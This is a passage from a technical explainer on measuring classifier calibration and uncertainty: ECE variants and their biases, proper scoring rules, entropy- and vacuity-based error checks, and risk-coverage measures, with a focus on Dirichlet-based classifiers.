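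Nixon and colleagues also tested how much the number of bins affects the ranking of several methods for correcting one network's probabilities. They compared the rankings from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average rank correlation was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, so equal-count rankings depended less on the arbitrary choice of how many bins to use.

The drawback of equal-count bins is that they can be very wide where predictions are sparse. If 900 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence above 0.9, ten equal-count bins put the other 100 into a single bin, which may stretch from 0.3 to 0.9. Overconfidence in one part of that range can then cancel underconfidence in another. Equal-count bins are still the better default for computing ECE, since so few predictions barely affect it, but it's worth also drawing the diagram with equal-width bins if the less confident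 predictions matter.

### Top class or every class

ECE in its usual form checks only the probability of the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. ECE would check only the 50%, but a doctor would also want the 10% to be accurate.

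Pooling the classes can also hide errors in the top probability. Suppose a classifier labels half of its photographs "cat" and half "dog", always with confidence 0.8. It is correct for 90% of the photographs it labels "cat" and 70% of those it labels "dog". Overall it is correct 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is off by 0.1 for each label.

Kull and colleagues distinguish three kinds of calibration. A classifier is confidence-calibrated if its top probability matches its accuracy, which is what ECE tests. It is classwise-calibrated if, for every class, the inputs given probability $q$ for that class belong to it with frequency $q$. Full calibration is the strictest and requires that, among inputs with the same vector of class probabilities, the class frequencies equal that vector.

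Testing classwise calibration takes one reliability diagram per class, with that class's predicted probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. The summary measure averages the gaps over classes:

$$\text{classwise-ECE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \sum_b \frac{n_{bk}}{N} \, \big| \mathrm{freq}(b, k) - \mathrm{prob}(b, k) \big|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of inputs in bin $b$ for class $k$, $\mathrm{freq}(b,k)$ is the share of them that belong to the class, and $\mathrm{prob}(b,k)$ is their mean predicted probability for it. Kull and colleagues show why calibration should be measured for each class, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling lowered the network's ECE from 0.045 to 0.008, but its probabilities remained systematically too high for one class and too low for another. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same constant,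 so it cannot correct errors that differ by class.

The maximum classwise-ECE depends on the number of classes, $K$. For each class, the weighted gaps sum to at most the average predicted probability plus the class's frequency. These limits add up to 2 over all classes, so classwise-ECE, which averages over the classes, can't exceed $2/K$. A classifier with 100 classes that is wrong every time with full confidence would have an ECE of 1 but a classwise-ECE of only 0.02. A small classwise-ECE may therefore reflect a large number of classes, so values are only comparable between classifiers with the same number of classes.

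The names are also confusing. Nixon and colleagues call the classwise measure "static calibration error", but according to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used implementation pools the classes before measuring the gaps, so errors in different classes can cancel. Kumar and colleagues abbreviate their classwise measure, the marginal calibration error, to MCE, which elsewhere often stands for maximum calibration error.

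Binning can't test full calibration with more than a few classes. There are 92,378 probability vectors over ten classes whose entries are all multiples of 0.1, so an ordinary test set would leave most cells of even this coarse grid empty.

### Average, squared or maximum gap

ECE averages the absolute gaps (the L1 norm). Kumar and colleagues instead square the gaps, average them and take the square root (the L2 norm), which gives more weight to large gaps. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends considering it where users want to avoid risk. All three are 0.05 in the worked example because every bin has the same gap.

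The maximum gap is very sensitive to small bins. Adding one correct prediction with confidence 0.35 creates a bin with a gap of 0.65. This raises the maximum from 0.05 to 0.65, while ECE rises only to 0.051. The maximum is therefore informative only if every bin holds enough predictions.

Nixon and colleagues recommend the L2 norm, but their evidence is mixed. They tested how well different calibration measures agreed when ranking ten models. On CIFAR-10, measures based on the L2 norm agreed better than those based on L1, with average rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.43. On MNIST, the L1 measures agreed better, with an average of 0.35 compared with 0.19 for L2. Rankings based on L1 also depended less on the number of bins. There is little reason to depart from the usual L1 norm in ECE, as long as a comparison uses one norm throughout.

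These settings can decide which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues combined five of them into 32 calibration measures and used these to rank eight ways of correcting the same CIFAR-10 network. Six of the eight methods came first on at least one measure. In one case, leaving out class probabilities below 0.01 moved isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, from last place to first. ECE therefore needs to be reported with its settings, and a small difference between two methods deserves little weight unless it remains when the bins change.

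### Why ECE is biased upward

Take a bin of 50 predictions, all with confidence 0.8, from a perfectly calibrated classifier. On average 40 of them will be right, but the number in a particular test set may well be 37 or 44. The standard deviation of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} = 0.057$$

The average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the bin will show an average gap of about 0.045 even though the true gap is zero. Adding more bins doesn't remove this error, because ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in each bin before summing. With 1,000 such predictions in 20 bins of 50, the expected ECE is still about 0.045. Using five bins of 200 would reduce it to about 0.023.

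*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that the bias is largest for the best-calibrated classifiers. If the true accuracy in the bin of 50 were 0.7 instead of 0.8, noise would sometimes widen the gap and sometimes narrow it, and the average measured gap would be about 0.103, only 0.003 too high. Differences between classifiers therefore look smaller than they are. Here, a true difference of 0.10 in calibration error would appear to be about 0.06.

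By the same calculation, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences and bin sizes of the worked example would have an average ECE of about 0.016, so the observed 0.05 is good evidence of miscalibration. With a tenth of the data, in bins of 20, 30 and 50, that average would be about 0.049, and an ECE of 0.05 would be typical of a calibrated classifier.

ECE therefore has two errors that depend on the number of bins. With too few bins, real gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel within a bin, and with too many, each bin holds so few examples that chance creates false gaps. Hoarau (2026) proves in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that ECE converges to the true calibration error if the amount of data grows without limit and the bins then become ever narrower. The proof assumes that accuracy does not change abruptly with confidence. Kumar and colleagues show that without such an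 assumption, for any fixed set of bins, some classifiers have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

### Correcting for chance

One remedy is to subtract the gap expected from noise. Kumar and colleagues adopt such a correction from meteorology for the squared error. In the notation used for ECE, the debiased estimate is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left[ \big(\mathrm{conf}(b) - \mathrm{acc}(b)\big)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(b)\,(1 - \mathrm{acc}(b))}{n_b - 1} \right]$$

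For the worked example, this lowers the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0020, and its square root from 0.050 to 0.045. With the same gaps but a tenth of the data, 100 predictions, the estimate of the squared error is −0.0026. A true squared error can't be negative, so these predictions are best read as providing no evidence of miscalibration.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed to reach a given relative accuracy is roughly proportional to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but only to the square root of that number for the corrected one. In a test on CIFAR-10, they estimated the calibration error from small samples and compared it with the error on all 7,000 images in their evaluation set. The corrected estimates were much closer, especially with few images or many bins. The correction removes only the noise, so the estimate still misses real gaps that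 cancel within a bin.

### Smoothing instead of binning

Predictions with nearly equal confidence, such as 0.799 and 0.801, may fall into different bins. Kernel methods replace the bins with a weighted average. To estimate the accuracy at confidence 0.8, they average the correctness of all predictions, giving more weight to those with confidence near 0.8. The reliability diagram is then a smooth curve instead of a row of points.

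Błasiok and Nakkiran use such a curve to address a more basic flaw in ECE, which is that a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly. If two classes are equally common and a classifier gives the first a probability of 0.5 for every input, it is perfectly calibrated. If its output then changes to 0.501 for inputs of the first class and 0.499 for inputs of the second, the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, because every output of 0.501 should now be 1. Binned ECE makes the same jump if a bin boundary lies at 0.5.

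Their smooth ECE avoids this by averaging the differences between outcome and stated probability over neighbouring predictions before taking absolute values. The width of the neighbourhood, called the bandwidth, acts like bin width. Widening it lowers the measured error, so only one bandwidth equals the error it produces. The method uses that bandwidth, so the user doesn't have to choose one. In one of their examples, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138 ± 0.016. Their Python package, relplot, draws the curve with error bands and makes the line thicker where there are more predictions. The package works for Dirichlet-based classifiers if the user supplies the confidences and whether each prediction was right.

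*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another measure called "smooth ECE", but with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01, so a paper that reports smooth ECE should cite the one it used. The review also covers an estimator of full calibration error that weights neighbours with a "Dirichlet kernel", which is again unrelated to Dirichlet-based classifiers.

The jumps may not matter much in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with a continuous version that smooths the logits, using pre-trained image classifiers, and found that the two stayed close. Smoothing doesn't replace the histograms. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) drew smooth ECE diagrams for two correction methods and found them hard to tell apart without also showing how much information the corrected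 probabilities retain.

*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) plots cumulative differences instead, which requires neither bins nor a bandwidth. One sorts the predictions by confidence and plots a running total of correct answers minus confidence. The line is roughly level where the classifier is calibrated, climbs where it is underconfident and falls where it is overconfident. In the worked example, the line climbs to 10 after the first 200 predictions and to 25 after 500, then falls back to zero.

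### Testing the correction on fresh data

Berta and colleagues handle chance differently. They point out that binned ECE amounts to learning a correction, which replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy, and measuring the size of that correction on the same data. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shares this view, treating calibration measures as recalibration methods fitted to the test set. A correction measured on the data used to fit it always appears to find some miscalibration, so Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, learns the correction on one part of the test set and checks it on the rest.

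For the top class, the check needs only the direction of the correction. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $s_i$ be +1 if the correction would raise the confidence, −1 if it would lower it, and 0 if it would leave it alone. The estimate is the average over the held-out part:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i s_i \, (r_i - c_i)$$

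If the correction raises confidence where the classifier is underconfident and lowers it where the classifier is overconfident, all the terms are positive on average and the result matches the calibration error. A correction in the wrong direction makes the estimate too low. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the terms average out to zero. The procedure then rotates the data so that each prediction is used once for checking. On average, the estimate can't exceed the true error, whereas binned ECE usually overestimates it.

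To test this, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers with a known calibration error. They took the outputs of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data, trained a separate model to predict the true class from each classifier's output, and drew new labels from that model's probabilities. Those probabilities were therefore the exact true frequencies for the new labels. With two classes, most estimators that learn and measure on the same data overestimated the average absolute error on 69% to 98% of the label sets, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE.

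On the benchmark's two-class problems, ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE for accuracy in estimating calibration error, and estimators that learn and measure on the same data were better at ranking models. V-ECE had its clearest advantage for errors over all class probabilities, where it was the most accurate of the five methods but still recovered only about 71% of the true error in the median case. The benchmark included no image or text data, and many of the two-class models were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012. For a Dirichlet-based classifier, it seems reasonable to report both equal-count ECE and a cross-validated estimate. The first tends to be too high and the second too low, so a large gap between them would suggest that the test set is too small.

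### Error bars and a baseline

The usual way to put error bars on a calibration estimate is the bootstrap, which draws $N$ predictions from the test set with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results form an interval. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on the particular test set, but bootstrapping does not remove the upward bias. Even for a well-calibrated classifier, every resampled ECE will be above zero, so the whole interval will be too.

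Kull and colleagues test whether a classifier's ECE reflects miscalibration or just noise by comparing it with a baseline. They keep the classifier's probabilities but replace the true labels with random ones drawn from those probabilities, so that the classifier is perfectly calibrated by construction. Repeating this many times shows how large ECE gets by chance. For their temperature-scaled CIFAR-10 network, 170 of 10,000 random sets of labels gave a higher ECE than the actual 0.008, a p-value of 0.017.

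For a Dirichlet-based classifier, the random labels are drawn from the mean prediction. Drawing class probabilities from each Dirichlet and then a label from those probabilities would give a single label per input the same distribution. The test therefore does not depend on the Dirichlet's strength, and neither does ECE.

Neither procedure accounts for differences between training runs. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 100 softmax classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and the predicted probability of the true class for the same photograph varied considerably across the classifiers. Several runs are therefore needed to support a claim about a training method rather than one trained network.

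### A useless classifier with an ECE of zero

Suppose a test set has 100 equally common classes, and a classifier assigns every class a probability of 0.01 for every input. Whichever class it picks, its confidence is 0.01 and it is right 1% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its classwise-ECE is also zero, and it even satisfies full calibration. A Dirichlet-based classifier produces these probabilities whenever its concentration parameters are all equal, whether each is 1 or 100,000. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report a training run that collapsed into nearly this state and had a lower ECE than a successful one.

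Accuracy is enough to detect this case, but not subtler ones. Suppose two classifiers for a two-class problem are both right 80% of the time. Classifier A always has a confidence of 0.8, like the spam filter described earlier. Classifier B has a confidence of 0.99 on half of the inputs, where it is right 99% of the time, and 0.61 on the other half, where it is right 61% of the time. Both have an ECE of zero, but only B's confidence shows which answers are more likely to be right.

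Two other scores separate these classifiers. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y_i$, and the Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Both are averages over the test set, and lower is better:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \ln \hat p_{i, y_i} \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_k (\hat p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

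In the Brier score, $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class of input $i$ and 0 otherwise.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, 100 classes | 0.01 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| A, two classes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| B, two classes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The uniform classifier has a log loss of $\ln 100 = 4.61$ and a Brier score of $0.99^2 + 99 \times 0.01^2 = 0.99$. A perfect classifier would score zero on both.

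Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, stating $q$ gives an expected squared error of $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, which is 0.21 at $q = 0.7$, 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.30 at $q = 1$. With unlimited data, the true probabilities also give an ECE of zero, but so does ignoring the input and stating the class frequencies, so minimizing ECE does not necessarily lead to the true probabilities.

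### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration with how much the predictions distinguish between inputs. The split is easiest to see if the outcome is simply whether the prediction is right, as in a reliability diagram. The score is then the average of $(c_i - r_i)^2$. If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, it equals

$$\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \big(\mathrm{conf}(b) - \mathrm{acc}(b)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \big(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}\big)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\,(1 - \overline{\mathrm{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

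where $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the overall accuracy. The calibration term is the squared version of ECE. Resolution is large when accuracy differs widely between bins, and it is subtracted because such differences are useful. The last term depends only on the overall accuracy.

In the example of 1,000 predictions, the terms are 0.0025, 0.0129 and 0.1539, so the score is 0.1435. Perfect recalibration would remove the first term and lower the score to 0.1410, an improvement of less than 2%. The classifier has much more to gain from separating its right predictions from its wrong ones, which an ECE of 0.05 by itself would not show.

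The right-or-wrong version is useful for explaining a diagram but unsuitable for comparing classifiers. The uniform classifier would score 0.0099 on it, which looks excellent, because its confidence is always 0.01 and its answers are almost always wrong. The full Brier score applies the same split to each class's probability and adds up the results. Its uncertainty term depends only on how common the classes are, so it is the same for every classifier on a given test set. For the uniform classifier, the calibration and resolution terms are both zero, and the uncertainty term is the entire score of 0.99.

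Log loss splits in a similar way. As Berta and colleagues describe, the calibration part of any proper scoring rule is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would reduce the loss, and the rest is the loss that remains afterwards. For log loss, the calibration part is the average KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the predicted probabilities.

A proper score, such as the Brier score, should accompany every ECE, because ECE measures only calibration. A classifier can bring its calibration error to zero with no resolution at all, by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. The Brier score alone is not enough to tell whether a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, because greater accuracy can improve the score even as calibration gets worse.

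Log loss and the Brier score are both worth reporting for Dirichlet-based classifiers, because a classifier may have an advantage on the score it was trained to reduce. The squared-error term in the standard EDL loss is exactly the Brier score of the mean prediction, while softmax classifiers usually train on log loss. The two scores also penalize confident mistakes differently. The Brier score of a single prediction can't exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit for a softmax classifier. In standard EDL, adding one to the evidence for each class keeps every class probability at or above $1/S$, so the log loss of a prediction can't exceed $\ln S$, which is 3.40 for the output (28, 1, 1). This floor on the probabilities may account for part of a low average log loss, so the share of confident errors in the histogram is a useful check.

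## Checking whether high entropy and vacuity go with errors

People use predictive entropy and vacuity to decide which predictions to trust, which only makes sense if predictions with high entropy or vacuity are wrong more often than those with low values. A reliability diagram can't test either measure, because neither is a probability that the prediction is correct.

### Error rate against entropy

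The simplest check copies the reliability diagram. One sorts the test predictions into bins by entropy and plots the error rate of each bin against its mean entropy. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019), in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, turned this plot into a single number, the uncertainty calibration error (UCE). They normalize the entropy by dividing it by $\ln K$ and average the gaps as in ECE:

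$$\mathrm{UCE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big| \mathrm{err}(b) - \mathrm{ent}(b) \big|$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(b)$ is the share of wrong predictions in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{ent}(b)$ is the mean normalized entropy of all predictions in the bin. By this definition, 20% of the predictions with a normalized entropy of 0.2 should be wrong. Laves and colleagues applied the measure to networks that they ran many times with random parts switched off, but it needs only class probabilities, so it also works for the mean prediction of a Dirichlet. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) reports it alongside ECE to get around the limits of confidence when there are many classes.

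As defined, UCE can penalize a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and its error rate is 0.10, but its normalized entropy is 0.47, so its UCE is 0.37. If it kept the same probabilities but was right only 53% of the time, its UCE would be about zero. With two classes, a low UCE can therefore be a sign of severe overconfidence.

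Changing the target line does not help much. For two classes, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) suggests a line with a slope of 0.5, because the highest entropy goes with an error rate of one half. That line is correct only at its ends, and at a confidence of 0.9 it gives an error rate of 0.23 instead of 0.10. The correct target for two classes is a curve. With three or more classes, no curve is correct, because predictions with the same entropy can have different error rates. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135) both have an entropy of 0.693, but if they are calibrated, the first is wrong 50% of the time and the second 23%.

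Normalizing the entropy makes it depend on the number of classes. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an expected error of 50% however many classes there are, but its normalized entropy is 1 with two classes, 0.63 with three and 0.15 with a hundred.

In a longer paper, *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) conceded that the match with the error rate "does not generally apply to entropy". The paper includes reviews from a conference that had rejected it, and one reviewer saw no clear connection between normalized entropy and error. Laves and colleagues replied that UCE at least detects a useless classifier. One that always gives two equally common classes a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but a UCE of 50%. However, those probabilities are correct, so the 50% is not a calibration error. UCE also fails to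 detect such a classifier when there are many classes. With 100 classes, the uniform classifier has a normalized entropy of 1 and an error rate of 0.99, so its UCE is only 1%.

In *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, Thompson and Desai (2026) tested UCE on simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction. They drew class probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then drew each "true" class from those probabilities, with 3 or 10 classes and up to ten million samples. ECE shrank towards zero as the number of samples grew, but UCE levelled off above zero in every setting, with both equal-width and equal-count bins.

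The results of Laves and colleagues show the same problem on real images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 8.41% to 0.47%, but UCE only fell from 7.60% to 5.27%. On photographs of house numbers, the 2020 paper reports classwise versions of both measures, and there they moved in opposite directions. For one of the two networks, temperature scaling lowered the classwise ECE from 2.91% to 2.06% and raised the classwise UCE from 2.47% to 5.08%. (On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the two measures did fall together.)

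Thompson and Desai propose a replacement, the variation calibration error. Within each entropy bin, they sort every prediction's probabilities from largest to smallest, average the sorted lists and take the entropy of the result. They compare this with the entropy of the observed distribution of ranks, which is how often the true class was ranked first, second and so on. For the classifier that predicts with probability 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, both entropies are 0.47, so the error is correctly zero. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) prefers this measure to UCE for the same reason.

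This measure has a serious gap too, because entropy doesn't depend on which class gets which probability. A classifier that predicts with 0.9 confidence and is wrong 90% of the time would also score zero. For calibration, it seems better to stay with ECE and the proper scores.

### What the plot can still show

Even without the diagonal, the plot shows how well entropy ranks predictions. If the error rate rises steadily with entropy, then entropy tends to rank wrong predictions above right ones. A low-entropy bin with many errors shows where this ranking fails, provided the plot also gives the number of predictions per bin.

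The same plot works for vacuity. It has no diagonal either, because vacuity only gives a lower bound on the error rate that the mean prediction implies. Standard EDL limits the confidence at a given vacuity, so the implied error rate is at least $(K-1)/K$ times the vacuity. With three classes and a vacuity of 0.3, that is at least 20%, but conflicting evidence can raise the implied error rate to as much as 67% at any vacuity.

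In each bin of entropy or vacuity, the observed error rate can be plotted beside the error rate that the mean prediction implies, which is the average of one minus the confidence. This can reveal calibration errors that a reliability diagram hides. Suppose 100 predictions all have a confidence of 0.7. Half have low vacuity, and 90% of these are right. The other half have high vacuity, and 50% of these are right. Overall, 70% are right, so ECE is zero. When the predictions are binned by vacuity, however, the observed error is 10% in one bin and 50% in the other, while the implied error is 30% in both. In this case vacuity carries information about errors that the confidence does not, as a user of EDL would hope.

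### Curves over a threshold

In the first EDL paper, Sensoy and colleagues rejected every prediction whose vacuity exceeded a threshold and plotted the accuracy of the rest as they lowered the threshold. Accuracy rose as the threshold fell, both on MNIST and on five classes of CIFAR-10. Later work on EDL has also favoured this kind of plot.

Such a curve does not show how many predictions remain at each threshold. At a vacuity threshold of 0.2, one classifier might keep 90% of its predictions and another 5%, and the second could look better because only the easiest inputs are left. Vacuity is also not on a common scale across classifiers, and training choices such as the weight of the evidence penalty shift it. Laves and colleagues drew a similar curve for entropy and found that temperature scaling made it almost a straight line, which they took as a sign of robust rejection. A straighter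 curve makes it easier to choose a threshold, but temperature scaling hardly changes how predictions rank, so rejecting the same number of them won't necessarily remove more errors.

Cumulative curves are the other common choice. They show the share of predictions with entropy at or below each value. Sensoy and colleagues drew them for inputs unlike the training data, such as letters shown to a network trained on digits. No prediction on such inputs can be right, so they wanted high entropy on all of them, which puts the curve near the bottom right corner. A network that returned the flat Dirichlet for every input would therefore have the best possible curve.

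Testing whether high entropy goes with errors requires two cumulative curves of entropy on the ordinary test set, one for right predictions and one for wrong ones. The curve for right predictions should rise at lower entropy. Suppose that 80% of the right predictions and 25% of the wrong ones have an entropy below 0.5. Rejecting everything above 0.5 then removes 75% of the errors and 20% of the right predictions. The error rate among the remaining predictions also depends on how common errors were to begin with, which the curves do not show. With 900 right predictions and 100 wrong ones, 720 right and 25 wrong would remain, an error rate of 3.4%. With 500 of each, 400 right and 125 wrong would remain, an error rate of 24%.

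### Counting accurate and certain predictions

Some papers fix one threshold and count. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, did this for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They divided each image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and called a patch accurate if at least about half of its pixels had the right label, and certain if its uncertainty was below the average on validation data. This gives four counts: accurate and certain ($n_{ac}$), accurate and uncertain ($n_{au}$), inaccurate and certain ($n_{ic}$), and inaccurate and uncertain ($n_{iu}$). They report three ratios:

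$$p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_{ac} + n_{ic}} \qquad p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{iu}}{n_{ic} + n_{iu}}$$

$$\mathrm{PAvPU} = \frac{n_{ac} + n_{iu}}{n_{ac} + n_{au} + n_{ic} + n_{iu}}$$

PAvPU stands for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty". *Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) applies the same counts to whole images, with the mean predictive entropy as a possible threshold. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) builds a training loss on the same idea.

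Unlike the two conditional probabilities, PAvPU is not easy to interpret. As Mukhoti and Gal point out, it equals the accuracy if the threshold is so high that every patch counts as certain, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time can reach 0.95 without marking any patch as uncertain. In their results for a network with dropout and entropy as the uncertainty, the three ratios were 0.987, 0.896 and 0.786. If these come from pooled counts, they imply that about 91% of the patches were accurate, so calling every patch certain would have raised PAvPU from 0.786 to about 0.91.

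Switching the same network from entropy to mutual information lowered $p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain})$ to 0.963 and $p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate})$ to 0.672, but raised PAvPU to 0.827. Mutual information missed more errors, but PAvPU rose because it also marked fewer accurate patches as uncertain, and accurate patches are far more numerous. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes a "PAvPU Surplus" to remove PAvPU's dependence on accuracy. For most purposes, it is simpler to report the two conditional probabilities and the share of predictions that count as certain.

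### The risk–coverage curve

All of these counts depend on one threshold, and thresholds on different scores are not comparable. A risk–coverage curve needs no threshold because it uses only the order of the scores. One sorts the predictions from most to least certain, accepts them one at a time, and records the coverage and selective risk after each. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted so far, and selective risk, or simply risk, is the error rate among them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives a general definition that allows other losses in place of the error rate. Hayta and colleagues plot accuracy instead of risk against coverage for spoken commands, which flips the curve vertically.

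Take five predictions which, from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Accepted | Coverage | Errors so far | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.400 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.197, and lower is better. The best possible order puts both errors last, which gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.4 and an area of 0.130. A random order has an expected area of 0.4, the overall error rate.

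The other standard summary is the AUROC for errors, the share of right–wrong pairs in which the wrong prediction is the more uncertain one. The five predictions form six right–wrong pairs. Five are in the correct order, but the wrong prediction in third place ranks as more certain than the right one in fourth. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the uncertainty score does no better than chance.

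If a Dirichlet-based classifier uses ReLU to compute evidence, every input without evidence has a vacuity of exactly one. The sorting routine orders these tied inputs arbitrarily, which can change the risk–coverage curve. To avoid this, one can accept the whole tied group at once or average over random orders. AUROC handles ties by counting each tied pair as half.

### Separating ranking from accuracy

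AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so readers can learn little about the quality of the uncertainty from it unless the accuracy is also reported. On a large test set with error rate $r$, the best possible area is $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, and a random order gives $r$. A classifier with 30% errors and a perfect ranking has an area of 0.050, the same as a classifier with 5% errors and random uncertainty scores.

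The usual correction subtracts the best possible area from the AURC to get the excess AURC, which is 0.197 − 0.130 = 0.067 in the example. The excess still depends on accuracy. With random scores, it is 0.25 at an error rate of 30% and 0.05 at 5%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. A normalized version divides the excess by the difference between the random and best areas, so random scores always get 1.

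In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to the risk's denominator, which is the number of accepted predictions. An error on a high-confidence prediction therefore raises the risk sharply at low coverage and still counts as coverage grows. In a test set of 1,000, an error on the most confident prediction adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking. They propose a generalized risk, which divides the number of errors among the accepted predictions by the size of the whole test set. An error on the most confident prediction then adds only twice as much to the area under the curve as one in the middle.

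The area under this new curve, the AUGRC, has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC}) \cdot \mathrm{acc} \cdot (1 - \mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac12 (1 - \mathrm{acc})^2$$

The last term is the area for a perfect ranking, and the rest is the area added when errors are ranked as less uncertain than correct predictions. For the five predictions, AUGRC is 0.167 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC.

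These measures can give conflicting results when a classifier clearly improves. Suppose the classifier now gets the last of the five predictions right and nothing else changes.

| Order, most certain first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.12 |
| right, right, wrong, right, right | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.10 |
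| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.08 |

The second row has one fewer error than the first, which can only help the user. AURC and AUGRC both improve, but AUROC falls from 0.83 to chance and the excess area nearly doubles, because the classifier had flagged the removed error as uncertain. More accurate classifiers may therefore have lower AUROCs just because their remaining errors are harder to spot.

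Traub and colleagues found that the choice of measure affects which uncertainty scores rank highest. They ranked 13 scores on six datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, averaging ranks over 500 resampled test sets, and the top three differed between the two measures on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one score came with higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than another but had a worse AURC. They attribute this to a few of the 446 errors, which were made with very high confidence on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

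AUROC can compare how well vacuity and entropy detect errors in one fixed classifier, since accuracy is the same for every score. For comparisons between classifiers, reporting accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC together is safer. A user with a particular error rate in mind still needs the risk–coverage curve.

### Abstaining on skin lesions

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested a Dirichlet-based score by letting each classifier abstain when the total variance of its Dirichlet was too high. They used DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes. On a separate calibration set, they chose the variance threshold at which about 10% of the accepted predictions were wrong, then applied it unchanged to 1,002 test images.

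They compared three models. "Digamma" is an EDL classifier trained with the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet. "Exponential" is an EDL classifier trained with the squared-error loss and the KL penalty, and it uses an exponential function to turn the network's outputs into evidence. The third is an ensemble of 50 softmax networks, whose outputs they used to estimate a Dirichlet for each image.

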